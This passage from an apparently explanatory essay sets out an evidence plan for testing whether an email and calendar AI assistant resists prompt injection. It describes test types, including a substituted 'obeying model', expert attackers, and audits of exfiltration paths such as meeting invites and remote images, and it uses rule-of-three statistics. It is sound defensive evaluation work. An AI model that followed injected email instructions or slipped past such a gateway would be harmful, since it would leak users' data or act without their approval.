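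Many incidents also go unseen. Data theft may leave no trace the user can see, as in the Radware attack, and an employee who acts on a false summary may never learn that it was false. If a company would notice only one leak in ten and has noticed none, the expected total for that period could still be as high as about 30, by the rule of three. A clean record is much stronger evidence that containment works if the company also knows that many injections fooled the model and that it would probably have noticed any harm.

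### An evidence plan for an inbox assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant that can read an employee's inbox and calendar, summarise mail, draft replies and add meetings to the employee's own calendar. The assistant has no web access. The company's written claim might be that nobody outside the company, however many emails or invitations they send, can make the assistant do either of the following:

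- send anything to anyone, unless the employee has approved that exact recipient and text;
- delete or change an existing email or calendar entry.

The claim assumes that every request passes through one gateway, that the gateway and the approval screen work correctly, and that the assistant has no other connection to the outside. It doesn't cover an attacker who has taken over an employee's account. The remaining risks include false summaries, bogus meetings and harmful messages that the employee approves.

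The claim rules out every unapproved message, including harmless ones. This is stricter than ruling out leaks of confidential information, but much easier to check. Software can detect whether a message was sent, but not always whether its wording revealed confidential information.

| Evidence | What the testers do | Result that counts against the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying model | Replace the model with one that requests whatever each test email or invitation asks for, with many variations | An unapproved message goes out, or an existing item changes |
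| Informed attackers | Give outside experts the policy and a copy of the assistant for a month | The same outcomes, or serious harm missing from the list of remaining risks |
| Audit of paths | Try adding an outside guest to a meeting, accepting an invitation and displaying an email with a remote image | The outside guest, the organiser or the image's server receives anything without approval |
| Check of assumptions | Send two requests at once, and look for other connections and stored passwords | A request avoids the gateway |
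| Ordinary work | Run the same tasks with and without the monitor, and count approvals | The monitor costs more than 10 percentage points of completed tasks, or the assistant asks for more approvals than the company decided to allow |

The calendar needs as much attention as the inbox, because adding a guest usually sends that person an email, and accepting an invitation tells the organiser that the employee is free.

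An unapproved message in any test refutes the claim. A request that bypasses the gateway undermines the argument for the claim, even if nothing has leaked yet. Poor results on ordinary work don't refute the claim, but they would be a good reason for the company not to use the assistant.

The company may also want evidence that fewer than 0.1% of attacks cause a forbidden outcome. By the rule of three, this takes about $3/0.001 = 3{,}000$ trials without a failure, using attacks drawn at random from a large pool. Ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances, so repeating one request 3,000 times would count as only one trial. If any trial fails, the original claim is false, and the testers have to fix the flaw and restart the count.

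Even 3,000 clean trials wouldn't limit an adaptive attacker to a 0.1% success rate. Suppose one in every 10,000 emails in the pool gets past the gateway. The chance that 3,000 random trials would all miss the flaw is

$$0.9999^{3000} \approx 74\%.$$

An attacker can search for an email that works and then send it to every employee, and it may succeed every time. The company would therefore learn more from a month of determined effort by informed attackers than from more random trials. Making the gateway small enough for people to inspect completely would also help.

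The company also has to decide which tests to repeat when something changes. If it replaces the assistant's model, it can keep the results from the tests with the obeying model, but it has to measure again how well the assistant does ordinary work. If it gives the assistant a web browser, it has to repeat the audit and the attacks.
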